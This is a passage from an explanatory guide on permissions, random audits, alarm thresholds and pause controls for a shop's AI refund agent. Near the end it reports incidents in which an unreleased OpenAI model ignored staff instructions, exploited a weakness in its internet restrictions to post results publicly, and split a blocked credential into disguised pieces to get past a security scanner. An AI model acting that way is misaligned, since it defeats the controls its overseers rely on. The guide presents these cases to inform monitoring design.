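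Later data show how much the results depend on the user. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) measures who made the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it. A typical instruction led to 12 actions when it came from an expert in the subject and five when it came from a novice.

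Novices' sessions ended in verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for intermediate and more expert users. Verified success required hard evidence, such as passing tests, so these figures understate how often the work was good. When a session ran into trouble, novices abandoned it 19% of the time and others 5% to 7%. The comparison adjusts for the type and value of the work, but Claude rated both the user's expertise and the outcome from the same transcript, so a session that went well may have made its user look more expert. Even so, a company that tests an agent with its specialists shouldn't assume that its trainees will get the same results.

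### Permission for each kind of request

The shop's evidence supports different permissions for different requests:

| Kind of request | Permission now | What would justify more |
|---|---|---|
| Routine, within the operating conditions | Unsupervised, with an audit | – |
| Conflicting records, agent at least 96% confident | Clerk approves each decision | Passing a test on these requests |
| Conflicting records, agent less confident | Clerk approves each decision | A higher success rate at that confidence |
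| Disputed | None, and the specialist doesn't see the agent's answer | A success rate above 66%, which would make review cheaper than the specialist |
| Parcels from an untested courier | Suggestions only | Passing a test on the courier's logs |

The second row is the obvious place to widen the agent's permission. The agent gets 98% of these 600 monthly requests right, against a standard of 95.8%. But it has only a 24% chance of getting 71 in a row right (0.98⁷¹). The shop would do better to test about 410 requests and allow up to ten failures. This agent would then pass about 80% of the time, while one that just missed the standard would still pass no more than 5% of the time.

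The approval stage can supply the test cases in about three weeks if senior staff decide each one without seeing the agent's answer. If the agent passes, the shop could start by letting it issue refunds of up to $20 without approval and raise the limit later. But small refunds may be easier to judge than large ones, so success with them wouldn't be enough to justify a higher limit.

Letting the agent settle these 600 requests alone would save the shop only $624 a month in reviews and missed errors. Auditing 150 of them at $2 each to check that the permission was still justified would use up nearly half of that saving.

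### Auditing decisions that nobody reviewed

Once the agent acts alone on routine requests, nobody sees its errors unless a customer complains or the shop looks for them. Suppose the shop audits a random 3% of the 9,000 requests. This gives 270 checks a month, at a cost of $540. With the usual error rate of 1%, staff should find 2.7 errors on average, but the number will vary by chance, so the shop needs a threshold for raising an alarm. If it chooses seven errors, the chance of an alarm at a true error rate e is:

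1 − Σ C(270, i) · eⁱ · (1 − e)²⁷⁰⁻ⁱ, summing from i = 0 to 6

| True error rate | Errors expected in 270 checks | Chance of an alarm that month |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.7 | 2% |
| 2% | 5.4 | 30% |
| 5% | 13.5 | 98% |
| 6.25% | 16.9 | Over 99% |

The audit would almost certainly catch a rise in the error rate to the break-even point of 6.25%, or to 5%, as happened with the second courier's logs. It would probably miss a doubling from 1% to 2%. If the rate stayed at 2%, the audit would have a 34% chance of raising no alarm in three months, and the agent would have made 270 extra errors by then.

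Failing to notice a rise in the error rate to 2% could be harmful even though 2% still meets the shop's standard, because the extra errors could all come from one source. If the agent began to get half of its decisions wrong on a new product line with 180 requests a month, the overall rate would rise only to about 2%.

If the shop raised its checks to 1,800 a month and set the alarm at 28 errors, it would catch the doubling about 93% of the time, again with a false alarm in about 2% of months. The checks would cost $3,600 a month, as much as all the agent's errors on routine requests normally cost.

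The shop could instead add up three months of the smaller audit and raise an alarm at 15 errors. This would catch the doubling about 65% of the time, roughly the same as three separate monthly audits. The chance of a false alarm over the three months would be 2% instead of 6%. However, a sudden failure could run for longer, so the shop should keep the monthly alarm for large changes.

These figures assume the auditors recognise every error. If they missed a fifth, the chance of catching a doubling in one month would fall from 30% to about 15%.

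Auditing a fixed percentage also produces too few checks for some kinds of request. Auditing 3% of the 600 conflicting requests would mean 18 checks a month. Even if the agent's error rate on these requests rose to 10%, the checks would have a 15% chance of finding no errors.

Changes in the requests are easier to detect than changes in the error rate, because nobody has to grade anything. A program can count new couriers, product lines, languages and return codes across all 9,000 requests, and staff can then audit more of the requests that contain them. They should keep the results of these extra audits separate from those of the random sample.

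### Pausing and restoring permission

After an alarm, the shop should give the system less freedom while staff look for the cause. It may not be able to send every file to the clerk, since the extra 9,000 a month would take nine times as long as the 1,000 she used to read. It should therefore be able to suspend the system's permission for a single courier, product line or type of payment. Some products don't allow this. Of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues examined, 20 had a documented way to pause or stop them, and four acted autonomously without one. Some business platforms could only stop every agent at once or withdraw the deployment.

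OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case in which the company withdrew permission. It had given some staff access to an unreleased model that could work alone for very long periods. The model had gone through the existing tests for internal use, but it then behaved in ways those tests had not revealed.

In one case, staff told the model to post its results from a public programming contest only to Slack, the company's messaging service, but the contest's instructions were to submit results to a public website. The model followed the contest's instructions. It spent an hour finding a weakness in the restrictions on its internet access, then posted the results publicly. Earlier models had given up at the same obstacle.

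In another case, a security scanner detected a login credential and blocked the model. The model then split the credential into two disguised pieces and reassembled them while the program was running. Each step could look acceptable by itself, so a system that approved actions one at a time could miss their combined effect. The shop's $100 limit has the same weakness if the agent can pay one customer $80 five times.

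OpenAI paused access. It turned the incidents into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions over long sessions, and built a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session for the user to inspect. It then replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. The company restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

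This is the right sequence of steps, but OpenAI's account gives no error rates and comes from the company that wanted the model back in use. The replay used known problems, so it is weaker evidence about new ones. The "low severity" cases include a command that would have shut down every process the model had permission to stop, and it failed only because it timed out. A shop restoring its agent's permission should test the repaired fault and then a fresh random sample of requests, because the repair may have affected other requests.

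### What reopens the judgement

Some changes should prompt a review before any errors appear. Feng and colleagues propose certificates that set the highest level of autonomy for a particular agent in a particular environment. An independent body would test the agent before issuing one, and the developer would have to renew it after changing the model, the tools or the environment, with a quicker procedure for minor updates. The shop can apply the same rule to its own permissions:

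| Change | What the shop should do before the agent acts alone again |
|---|---|
| New model version, settings or instructions | Repeat the test for every kind of request the agent settles alone |
| New tool or wider access | Test the tasks that use it, including attacks, and check the hard limits |
| New group of users | Test a random sample of their requests |
| New return policy | Test requests on which the old and new rules disagree |
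| New mix of cases | Recalculate the overall error rate, the clerk's workload and the audit |
| Serious incident | Suspend the affected permission, find the cause and add the case to the tests |

To apply the first row, the shop must know when the model has changed. If its supplier updates models automatically, the shop should ask for a fixed version or set its software to stop unsupervised payments whenever the version number changes.

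A change in the mix of requests doesn't by itself alter the agent's success rate on each kind, so the shop can keep its separate permissions. But it can weaken the audit if the shop checks a fixed percentage of requests. At Christmas, routine requests fall from 9,000 a month to 7,000, so a 3% sample falls from 270 checks to 210. If the alarm still goes off at seven errors, the chance of catching a doubling of the error rate drops from 30% to about 13%. The shop can prevent this by checking 270 routine requests a month, however many come in.
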